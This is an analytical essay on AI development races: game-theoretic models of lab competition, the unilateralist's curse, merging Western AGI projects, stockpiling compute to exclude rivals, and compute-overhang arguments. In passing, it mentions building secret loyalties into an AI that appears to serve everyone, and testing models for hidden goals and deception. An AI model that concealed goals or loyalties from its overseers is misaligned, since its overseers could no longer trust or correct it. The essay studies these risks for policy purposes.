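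A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the hazard, the accumulated risk of catastrophe, by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a lab values a reward that comes a month later), κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. N multiplies r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With Gan's numbers, the required reduction is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Under a rule that set the same pace for all labs, a month's delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of only 0.25%.

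The table shows what this does to the length of the period and the probability of catastrophe.

| Arrangement | Length | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes that the total danger at a given speed is the same for any number of labs, so the first three rows differ only because of how hard the labs race. The percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and chose κ so that three labs spend half their compute on capabilities. When he starts from 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. That is still a large reduction, but it prevents far fewer catastrophes than when he starts from 75%.

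A lab that slows down alone achieves much less. If only one of the three slowed to the common rule's pace, the other two would cut the share of compute they spend on capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall only to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can convincingly commit to caution, because its competitors should then slow down too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. If the danger to their profits is low, they race. If it is high, each prefers to wait for safety research to catch up, as long as the other waits too. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each expects of the other. Slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since one could build a large lead before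 the other could respond.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about capabilities, while Armstrong and colleagues find that it adds to the danger. They differ largely because the teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other continuously, and each can speed up again if the other does. Real developers are more like these firms, but only while there are few enough of them to keep track of each other.

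Publishing research goes further than revealing capabilities. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish every finding slow to the pace of the common rule, since none of them can get ahead. But the model assumes a fixed number of labs and leaves out foreign rivals. The result does not carry over if there is an overhang, because publishing the missing method could increase the number of capable labs from five to fifty.

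Competition can also slow developers down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay a release to learn from their rivals' experiments. A race to release too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, as they would be if many developers had copied the same leaked method.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some experimental evidence. In each round, two players chose between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 1.5 times as long and paid more immediately. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize but risked a setback, and that risk grew with the share of their steps that were unsafe. Players took more unsafe steps when they fell behind, which fits the prediction that weaker competitors take more risks. The setback affected only the player who had taken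 the risks, so the experiment does not show what people would do if everyone might be harmed.

### When one mistaken developer is enough

Extra developers can be dangerous even if none of them wants to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each person estimates whether the action would do good, and each can be wrong. If the action would do harm, the person who overestimates its value most decides whether it happens.

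Suppose that each of n developers wrongly decides to go ahead with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so at least one goes ahead with probability:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If p is 1%, the chance that at least one developer goes ahead is 5% with five developers and 39% with fifty. With a thousand, it is almost certain. In one of the paper's examples, each person has a 16% chance of misjudging a harmful action as good, so with four people the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

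The paper gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as a real example. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits there, and for a long time nobody did. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

AI developers would not make mistakes independently. They read the same research and may use the same safety tests, so they might all make the same mistake. If they always agreed, at least one of fifty developers would be no more likely to make the mistake than a single developer would. But people who think powerful AI is safe are more likely to start AI companies, so p may be higher among developers than among experts in general.

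Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. They could discuss the evidence, defer to a group decision, or require a more favourable estimate before acting. In a standard example where estimates are typically off by 1, the best threshold for acting is an estimate of 0.54 with two people and 1 with four, instead of zero. Choosing the right threshold requires knowing roughly how many others could act, but after a sudden discovery, a developer might not know whether five or fifty others could use it.

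The same mathematics can count in favour of independent action, which *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends. If a single authority wrongly rejects 16% of good ideas, those ideas are lost. If five people with the same error rate judge independently and any of them can go ahead, all five reject a good idea only about 0.01% of the time. This is a strong argument for letting many people publish safety research or expose a dangerous product. It is a much weaker argument for letting many people train a system that could cause an irreversible disaster, because one wrong decision could outweigh many good ones.

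A group that needs everyone's consent has the opposite problem, since any member can block a good plan by mistake. Extra developers therefore make it harder to agree on a common rule and more likely that somebody acts without one.

### The case for fewer projects, and what it costs

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see merit in limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. They also think that a cautious public project could help, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful. A leading lab might limit its competition by buying the hardware that others would need.

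Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the most extreme form of concentration, in which the United States and its allies combine all their work on AGI. It concludes that such a project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that the question is very uncertain.

A merger might reduce racing less than expected, because teams within the merged project could still compete for resources and credit. Governments could also restrain separate companies through regulation, without a merger. Competition also helps safety in some ways. Companies examine one another's systems for faults and publish safety research to look responsible. If customers can tell which products are safer, companies have a reason to make theirs safer. The race models mostly leave out these benefits, since a team in them gains nothing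 from being safe except a lower chance of disaster.

The biggest drawback of concentrating development in a single project is the power it would give that project. It would control far more resources than any one of several projects would, and no competitor would push it to sell its best systems widely or cheaply. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can be more involved in one project than in five. Forethought worries that a small group could use such a project to seize permanent control of the country.

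Eliminating competitors also removes people who could notice that something was wrong. Engineers at rival labs know how these systems work and have a reason to expose misconduct. Without them, it would probably be easier to build secret loyalties into an AI, so that it served one person or faction while appearing to serve everyone. Rules could require outside inspections or let other companies sell access to the project's models, but a powerful project might later ignore those rules. Competition is harder to ignore because a company that does so loses customers.

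These dangers grow if the first developer can use its spare hardware to pull far ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, if progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happens next in the world. That project might give some of the power back, but nobody could force it to. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that having several projects could remove much of the danger. Fast progress therefore makes both a close race and a single winner more dangerous.

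Power may become concentrated even without a merger policy. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those in the railway industry could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Such mergers would have none of the public controls that a government might attach to a planned merger.

The effect on theft is harder to judge. One project has fewer security systems to defend than five, and it could use the government's best protection. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects combined. Suppose five projects hold equally advanced models, and a thief has an independent 10% chance of stealing each one. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 41% (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). Merging the projects would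 reduce the danger unless the extra attention raised the single project's risk above 41%, more than four times the risk each separate project faced.

Forethought expects a single project to make theft harder for most criminals, but is less sure it would stop China, which would have more reason to try. It also thinks the American government could require strong security at several companies. That might work for five companies but not for fifty, because protecting an advanced model from a foreign intelligence service is expensive.

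### How a rival state might respond

Combining Western projects would pool their compute and could increase America's lead over China. A bigger lead would give the United States more time to slow down when AI became dangerous. Forethought gives several reasons why this might not happen. China might combine its own projects, perhaps more efficiently. A single American project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause when the danger came.

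A wider gap can also make the leader's rivals less careful, because a state that is losing badly to an enemy it fears has little reason to be cautious. The 2022 draft by Emery-Xu and colleagues describes related work that finds more danger between bitter enemies when the gap is larger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, however, the weaker side avoids a risky technology until it has caught up, provided that it is far enough behind or only moderately hostile.

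Experts disagree about how dangerous the speed of such a race would be. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which states cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI and may misjudge them. She thinks a faster and more open race could be more stable.

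James Fearon, another contributor, argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. If leaders believed this, they would fear coming second less, which corresponds to a lower e in the race model. But Karl Mueller, also a contributor, points out that beliefs matter more than the facts, so a government that wrongly expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might still attack first. A single Western project could encourage that belief and would give the attacker an obvious target.

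Some safety rules would cost so little that they would hardly affect America's race with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times as much compute as China, or a lead of one or two years. It estimates that the safety laws then under discussion and the likely next round would together add 1–2% to the cost of training. America could then train a model 9.8 times as large as China's instead of ten times as large. The cost estimate is rough, but even if the true cost were several times higher, America could regulate several companies and stay well ahead.

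Gan's common rule would delay the most advanced AI by more than four years, while China's average lag is about seven months. If only American labs followed the rule, they would lose their lead long before the delay ended. Limiting the delay to 12 months would only reduce the risk from 75% to 47% in Gan's main example, and even a 12-month delay is longer than China's average lag. Slowing down enough to get most of the benefit would therefore require China's cooperation.

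Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same 2025 collection as Kreps and Brundage, doubt that a conventional arms-control treaty could provide it, because military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military systems recognisable. The cartel would be easier to form while only a few states and companies could build advanced AI.

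### How far the models support a policy

The race models support common rules more strongly than they support mergers. In Gan's main example, reducing the number of racing labs from three to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, while a common rule for all three lowers it to 6%. The rule would also leave three independent labs to check one another. But it would have to bind every lab and prevent secret research, and Gan doesn't calculate how well governments could enforce it.

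Reducing hostility between teams could lower the risk without some mergers. When teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, the risk in Armstrong's model depends on enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n), so halving either has the same effect. With five teams and µ = 2, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60% to 20%. Companies could lower e by agreeing to share profits or technology, but rival states seem unlikely to do the same with something that affects their security.

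Mergers help most when there are few developers. At µ = 2 and e = 1, going from three teams to two cuts the risk from 33% to zero if nobody knows any capabilities, but going from fifty to forty-nine lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In Gan's model, going from five labs to four makes no difference, because the labs go at maximum speed in either case. A government that wanted only a few developers would therefore have to act before an overhang let dozens in. After that, it would have to merge or stop almost all of them.

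None of this shows how large the effects would be in reality, because nobody has measured µ, e or m for AI development and the risk depends heavily on them. With five teams, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk is 90% if µ is 0.5 and zero if µ is 5. The models also assume that developers understand the danger and weigh it rationally, but a developer that thinks its system is perfectly safe will go ahead however many rivals it has.

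In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several other leading labs supported the idea. Later that month, the five leading AI companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. In his model, labs that do more safety work use part of the added safety to race faster, so raising the share of compute for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%.

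Joint limits on speed could conflict with competition law because companies would be agreeing to hold back a product. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics also warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. Gan suggests treating agreements about safety and the pace of research separately from agreements about prices or output. That would make abuse easier to detect, but established firms could still benefit from rules that newcomers found expensive to follow.

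Forethought describes arrangements between full competition and a single project. Companies could stay separate but need approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. Or a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Both would leave more independent centres of power than a merger, while giving someone the authority to stop a dangerous training run.

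The choice between these arrangements depends on whether one is more afraid of losing control of AI or of people using AI to take control. Forethought puts the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is one reason it considers concentrated power the greater worry. Someone who accepted the 75% in Gan's main example could reasonably prefer a single project despite its dangers, if there were good reason to expect that project to be cautious.

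## Buying compute ahead of rivals

A leading lab could try to limit the number of capable AI developers without waiting for a merger or a law. It could stockpile compute, buying or reserving more hardware than its current work requires before rivals can. The idea appeals most to people who think that one lab is more careful than the rest and that a hardware overhang would soon make many other developers capable.

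### An idea without a published proposal

The overhang argument implies stockpiling as an option, but nobody seems to have published a full case for it. Bergal thought AGI would be much more likely to go badly if more than a few well-resourced developers could build it. As a remedy, she suggested investing heavily in secrecy and information security, and did not mention buying hardware.

The closest analysis is *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarises a model of a race in which somebody subsidises one developer's compute. An enormous subsidy can make the race safer by giving that developer a decisive advantage, but a smaller one may make it more dangerous. A modest subsidy usually does more good if it goes to the leader, who then feels less pressure. Giving it to a developer further back narrows the gap with the leader. It is often unclear whether to favour a careful developer.

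A lab that stockpiles in effect subsidises itself, so its position in the race matters as well as its caution. In Armstrong's race model, when everyone knows every team's capability and enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the second team closes half the gap by buying hardware, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 80%, however good the second team's intentions are.

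A lab might stockpile compute to leave less for its rivals, or to keep a reserve for safety work at a critical time, such as the months when AI first becomes able to do most AI research. A reserve takes far less hardware and works without preventing rivals from buying their own.

### Leaving rivals less hardware

Suppose the world has 100 units of hardware and each able developer needs 10, so at most ten developers fit. If a leader holds 60, the remaining 40 leave room for four others. In general, if H is the world's hardware, S is the stockpile and q is the amount each developer needs, the number of others is at most:

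(H − S) ÷ q

Suppose supply then doubles to 200 units and better algorithms halve the compute each developer needs to 5. The leader's 60 units now leave 140 for everyone else, enough for 28 developers. To leave enough for only four again, the leader would have to hold 180 units, or 90% of the world's hardware.

| Situation | World's hardware | Need per developer | Others that fit if the leader holds 60 | Holding that leaves room for four |
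|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 10 | 4 | 60 |
| Supply doubles | 200 | 10 | 14 | 160 |
| Need halves | 100 | 5 | 8 | 80 |
| Both | 200 | 5 | 28 | 180 |
| New method cuts the need a hundredfold | 100 | 0.1 | 400 | 99.6 |

If AI hardware keeps growing at its recent rate and algorithms improve at Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold a year, the supply of compute would double and the amount needed would halve in about nine months.

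A sudden discovery would be worse for the leader. If it cut the compute needed a hundredfold, a lab holding 60% of all hardware would still leave enough for 400 other developers. Stockpiling is therefore least effective when the overhang is large, although that is when a worried lab would most want to rely on it.

The formula assumes that a developer without enough hardware cannot train at all, but one with 5 of the 10 units it needs can usually train for twice as long. A stockpile therefore delays rivals more than it excludes them. However, the remaining hardware may belong to many owners who are busy using it, so there would be room for fewer newcomers than the formula implies.

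Holding 60% would also cost more than any lab could pay. About 30 to 40 million H100-equivalents were probably in use in late 2026, so the leader would need 18 to 24 million. SpaceX was then asking about $5 an hour for an H200, which is as fast as an H100 but has more memory, according to a Chinese news report, 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Renting 20 million chips at that price would cost about $880 billion a year, and renting that many would push the price up.

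### What it costs to hold hardware

Chips lose value because newer ones do more for the same money. If price-performance doubles every two years, a rival can match a $10 billion purchase for $5 billion after two years and $2.5 billion after four. At that rate, the chips lose about 29% of their value, or $2.9 billion, in the first year.

Matching what the leader's machines could do on the day of purchase costs rivals even less than matching the machines themselves, because rivals also use better algorithms. At Tadepalli's rate, the same capability would cost about $800 million after two years. Better algorithms also improve what the leader can do with its chips, so it could still be ahead, but it would no longer be preventing rivals from reaching the level it had feared.

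Market prices do not follow this curve exactly. H100 rental prices rose during the 2026 shortage, so an early buyer could have profited. An owner's losses also depend on what it does with the hardware in the meantime.

| Form of holding | Keeps hardware from rivals? | Cost of holding | When the lab can redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | Yes | The full loss in value, with no income | At once if installed, months if not |
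| Chips in use | Yes | Little, if the work pays for itself | Within days, at the expense of customers or research |
| Chips rented out | Only if the owner turns rivals away | Rent covers some or all of it | When the lease or notice period ends |
| Contracts for future supply | Yes, if sellers cannot make more in time | Payments that may be due even if the lab no longer needs the chips | After delivery |

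Chips in a warehouse are a poor emergency reserve because installing them takes three to six months. A lab that wants to be able to expand quickly would do better to secure buildings and electricity early, since these take longer to arrange and lose value more slowly, and choose the chips later. According to *Anthropic, Amended*, an investors' newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic does roughly this in its own leased data centres, securing space early and putting off chip orders "until our specific compute needs are more certain".

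### When extra capacity keeps a competitor out

Economists have studied a similar tactic in ordinary industries. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), Michael Spence described an established firm that builds more capacity than it uses. A newcomer may stay out of the market because it can see that the firm could use the spare capacity to sell much more and lower the price.

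In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit asked whether an established firm would really flood the market once a newcomer had arrived, since doing so would hurt the established firm too. The newcomer should take the threat seriously only if the firm would then find it profitable to use its capacity. Having already paid for the hardware makes the threat more credible, because the firm no longer counts that money when it decides how much to sell.

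Suppose the price of an AI service is 100 minus the total number of units that firms sell. Each unit requires hardware that costs 30, plus 10 for electricity and other running costs. A newcomer has to pay all 40. An established firm that already owns its hardware considers only the 10. If it sells x units and the newcomer sells y, each firm's most profitable response to the other is:

x = (90 − y) ÷ 2 and y = (60 − x) ÷ 2

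These meet at x = 40 and y = 10, so the established firm would never sell more than 40 units after a newcomer arrived, however much hardware it owned. At that point the newcomer would earn 100 before paying the fixed cost of developing its model.

If the fixed cost is 150, the established firm can keep the newcomer out by owning hardware for 36 units. The newcomer's best response would be to sell 12 units, which would earn it 144, not enough to cover the fixed cost. Keeping the newcomer out reduces the established firm's profit only slightly, to 864 from the 900 it could make without the threat of entry.

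If the fixed cost is only 50, the firm would have to sell 46 units to keep the newcomer out. The firm could buy enough hardware to do that, but the newcomer would know that the firm would use only enough to sell 40. The newcomer would therefore enter and make a profit of 50.

The tactic therefore depends heavily on how much a newcomer must spend before it can sell anything. AI developers spend most of that money on experiments and training. A large overhang makes training cheap, so it lowers this barrier to entry too.

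Hardware that a lab would never want to use does not deter newcomers. In the example, the established firm uses all 36 units even when no newcomer appears. The money a lab spends on hardware must also be hard to recover. If a lab can easily rent out its chips, it gives up that rent whenever it uses them to undercut a newcomer, which makes the threat weaker. A contract that the lab must pay for in any case is a stronger commitment than one it can cancel.

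The newcomer in Dixit's model also cares only about profit. A government might build powerful AI at a loss for military reasons, and a rich company might do so in the hope of a later breakthrough. Low prices may keep such developers from winning customers, but do not stop them from training a model.

### The contracts of 2025 and 2026

AI companies have reserved large amounts of future hardware. In November 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, of which $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

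Companies have also made long-term agreements for memory and power. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, targeting 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month. That would be a large share of the world's output, but a letter of intent does not oblige anyone to buy. In June 2025 Meta signed a 20-year contract, starting in 2027, for the output of a nuclear plant in Illinois.

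Some of these reservations could fall through. Cape Fear Advisors found that about $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly a quarter, were conditional or could be canceled. For example, a $34.9 billion commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its site. Several suppliers also have to borrow money to buy the chips they have promised.

Anthropic bought compute to serve its customers and train new models, and nothing in its filings suggests that it wanted to leave less hardware for others. Because it had reserved too little, it spent $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on short-term compute, which cost significantly more than the compute it had under long contracts. Compute used up 58 cents of each dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before. These costs are the best argument for buying early, and that argument does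 not depend on keeping hardware from rivals.

Reserving too much compute is also risky. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for much of its compute even if it doesn't use it, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

### Labs that rent from their rivals

Owners of scarce hardware have often rented it to their competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, own part of the company, buy its products and compete with it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic warned investors its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from how it uses their machines. Anthropic is leasing its own data centres partly for this reason, and expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent over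 five years.

SpaceX went further by renting out hardware it had built for its own AI. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at the same time. It told investors in its stock-market filing that it could support its own AI while selling some capacity to others (quoted in Willison 2026).

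That first deal covered about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, which works out to roughly $5.30 per GPU-hour. The two companies then expanded it several times. By November the agreements were worth up to $120.5 billion, and monthly payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion, according to another Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

SpaceX had practical reasons to rent its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a rival. According to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, network delays and mismatched chips made it hard to connect the data centre to SpaceX's other sites. Newman, in Second Thoughts, said instead that xAI had become too weak to use it. On either account, the hardware was worth more to Anthropic than to its owner. A lab that kept such hardware idle to hold Anthropic back would have given up more than a billion dollars a month.

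Renting out hardware leaves the owner some power over the tenant. SpaceX can take its machines back at 90 days' notice once initial rental periods end in January and March 2027. When reports in November suggested that Anthropic might stop renting from SpaceX after the middle of 2027, Elon Musk replied that SpaceX would be glad to have the capacity back. A careful lab that depends on a rival's machines could lose them at a bad moment, although the rival would give up the rent.

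### Small firms, and the surplus of late 2026

The shortage was hardest on small buyers. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that start-ups that lease computing capacity and resell it struggled to find enough, and some began to buy their own chips. SpaceX charged about $15 an hour per GPU for a small cluster of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, while large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid about $10 to $12. In October even bitter rivals were allying to get compute, and executives had to intervene personally, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026).

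The market had changed by late November. SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters by 20–35%, to about what large customers paid, according to a summary by 钛媒体. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on some 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering to new tenants from early 2027 at about 23% below the current market price.

Some sellers had servers they could not sell, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Some AI developers had also rented more compute than they needed and were trying to resell it. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) describes brokers' accounts of these sales, including a sale by a well-known start-up that earned tens of millions of dollars a month.

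The size of the surplus is unclear. Prices for multi-year contracts had fallen considerably, but published indexes of rental prices had hardly moved. McKay thinks this may mean that the wrong companies held the hardware, rather than that total demand had dropped. However, those indexes mostly cover smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, and provide little information about the largest owners.

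Even so, a lab that signed a long contract at the height of the shortage could have been paying more than a newcomer within a few months. The developers that had reserved too much compute sold the surplus. A lab that stockpiled for safety would also be tempted to sell, particularly if it needed cash.

In the earlier example, a new method cut the compute needed to train powerful AI a hundredfold, so a rival could train it on the 50,000 returned chips alone. Anthropic, one of the largest users of compute in the world, was giving up this cluster.

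Governments have shut some rivals out more directly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes new curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. He expects the curbs to leave more hardware for American labs in the short term. Unlike a lab, which has to outbid everyone, a government can block a particular customer without buying any chips.

None of the companies in these deals has said that it was buying hardware to reduce the number of AI developers, so the deals are weak evidence about what a determined buyer could achieve. They are better evidence about incentives, because owners who could have denied compute to a competitor usually chose to supply it for money.

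### A reserve for safety work

Reserving some hardware for safety research would cost much less. A tenth of the 330,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could run about 15,000 copies of an advanced AI, which might test other models for hidden goals, look for ways to detect deception, or check research done by AI. At $5 per GPU-hour, those chips would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the reserve would add about 7% to its yearly spending on research compute.

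A lab could use its stockpiled chips to serve customers until it needed them for safety work. But the same chips could also be used to make the lab's AI more capable, and the pressure to do that would be greatest just when they were needed for safety.

OpenAI's experience is discouraging. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI more intelligent than people. Former staff and others told Fortune that the team never received that much and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for compute (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, 2024). OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

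A lab could make a stronger promise by letting an outside body control the reserve and decide when the hardware may return to other work. The lab would also have to say in advance what counts as safety research, because better methods for supervising AI can make the AI more useful and so help the lab compete.

Buying too much hardware could make it harder for a lab to be cautious. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion over 12 months, slightly more than four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was just under $17 billion. It told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A lab in that position could hardly stop selling its best model for six months because of a safety problem. A reserve that the lab could afford without further growth would not have this drawback.

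### Rivals' purchases and competition law

Rivals would probably respond to a stockpile by buying more hardware. Suppose a leader and its main rival hold 30 units of compute each, and four small developers hold 10 each. The leader buys 20 units from the small developers, and the rival buys the other 20. The two large labs now have 50 units each and no small developers remain, but the leader is no further ahead of its main rival.

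Whether buying compute ahead of rivals makes the race safer depends on what developers know about each team's capability. In Armstrong's model, having two teams instead of six reduces the danger if nobody knows any team's capability. If everyone knows every team's capability, only the gap between the top two matters, and having fewer teams behind them doesn't change that gap. The two remaining labs would also have paid more for their chips, and high prices would give manufacturers a reason to produce more.

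The best reply is that supply takes time to grow. A new chip factory takes four to five years to build, so a lab that signs contracts first could hold an advantage for a while. But Google designs its own chips and is far richer than OpenAI or Anthropic, so a small lab could not expect to outbid it.

Competition law would be another obstacle. A US appeals court found in 1945 that the aluminium producer Alcoa had illegally kept its monopoly, partly by repeatedly expanding capacity before competitors could enter. Later decisions have been more lenient. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed a complaint that DuPont had expanded production of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, to keep competitors out. The commission judged the expansion a reasonable response to lower costs and growing demand.

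A case about sawmills is closer to stockpiling. A competitor accused Weyerhaeuser of overpaying for logs to drive other mills out of business. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that a company making such a claim must show that the high prices caused the buyer to lose money on its finished products, and that the buyer would probably recover the loss later. A lab that bought chips for real work and made a profit on them would therefore be fairly safe in an American court.

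A lab that bought chips to keep them from others would face more legal risk, especially if it stated that purpose. Arguing that the public was safer with fewer competitors might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price because it feared that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. That case concerned an agreement between competitors rather than one company's purchases, but it suggests that courts would leave lawmakers to decide whether safety justifies less competition. A lab would therefore have good reason not to explain its plan in public, which would make it hard for anyone to check that the plan was about safety.

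### Which lab is careful enough

The case for stockpiling assumes that the lab that stockpiles is more careful than its rivals. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since its founders left OpenAI to start a company focused on safety. Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so developers who care about safety should be among the leaders, where they can study the most capable systems and influence how other companies and governments behave.

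Many people reject that description of Anthropic. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers objected that Anthropic warns of the danger of self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

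The statement does not settle whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, because a company can be unsafe and still be safer than the others. Its signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably had different reasons for signing. But the dropped commitments are a problem for anyone who would trust a lab with a stockpile, because the lab can change its safety policy in a day and still hold hardware contracts that last for years.

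OpenAI has also given safety as a reason for moving quickly. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that reaching AGI sooner would probably slow its later progress, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely objected that Altman's plans to expand the chip supply undermined this argument. A larger supply would leave more hardware for a sudden advance to use.

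Outsiders could judge labs by things they can check, such as whether a lab has delayed a profitable model because of a safety test or lets independent inspectors examine its systems. A lab that decides for itself whether it deserves a stockpile has an interest in deciding that it does. At most one of the five leading labs can be the most careful, but if each believes it is, all five have the same reason to buy.

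## Whether using more hardware now shrinks a later overhang

Altman's argument for reaching AGI sooner is that if developers already use most of the world's hardware, little remains for a sudden jump, so progress should stay gradual. The argument does not involve keeping hardware from rivals. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman (2023) wrote that many at OpenAI thought an early AGI would be safest if it had a slow "takeoff", the transition from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. He added that short timelines also seemed "more amenable to coordination", meaning that developers could cooperate more easily. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces and discusses the passage.

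### The case for spending early

If the largest training run uses a share s of the world's AI hardware, nobody can quickly do a run of the same length that is more than 1/s times as large. The largest possible jump is therefore a hundredfold if the share is 1%, but only tenfold if it is 10%. If developers go from 1% to 10% in stages, they make the first tenfold increase gradually, and people have time to study each model before the next one arrives.

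*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by Hadshar and Lintz, gives the strongest version of the argument, though neither author fully accepts it. They concede that a late AGI with a slow takeoff would be even safer. But waiting may make a slow takeoff less likely, because chip technology could improve suddenly, investors could suddenly offer far more money, or governments could ban large training runs and later lift the ban. More labs would also catch up, and some might be less cautious or based in countries that find it hard to cooperate. On this argument, moving early also keeps the number of developers small when they most need to agree to slow down.

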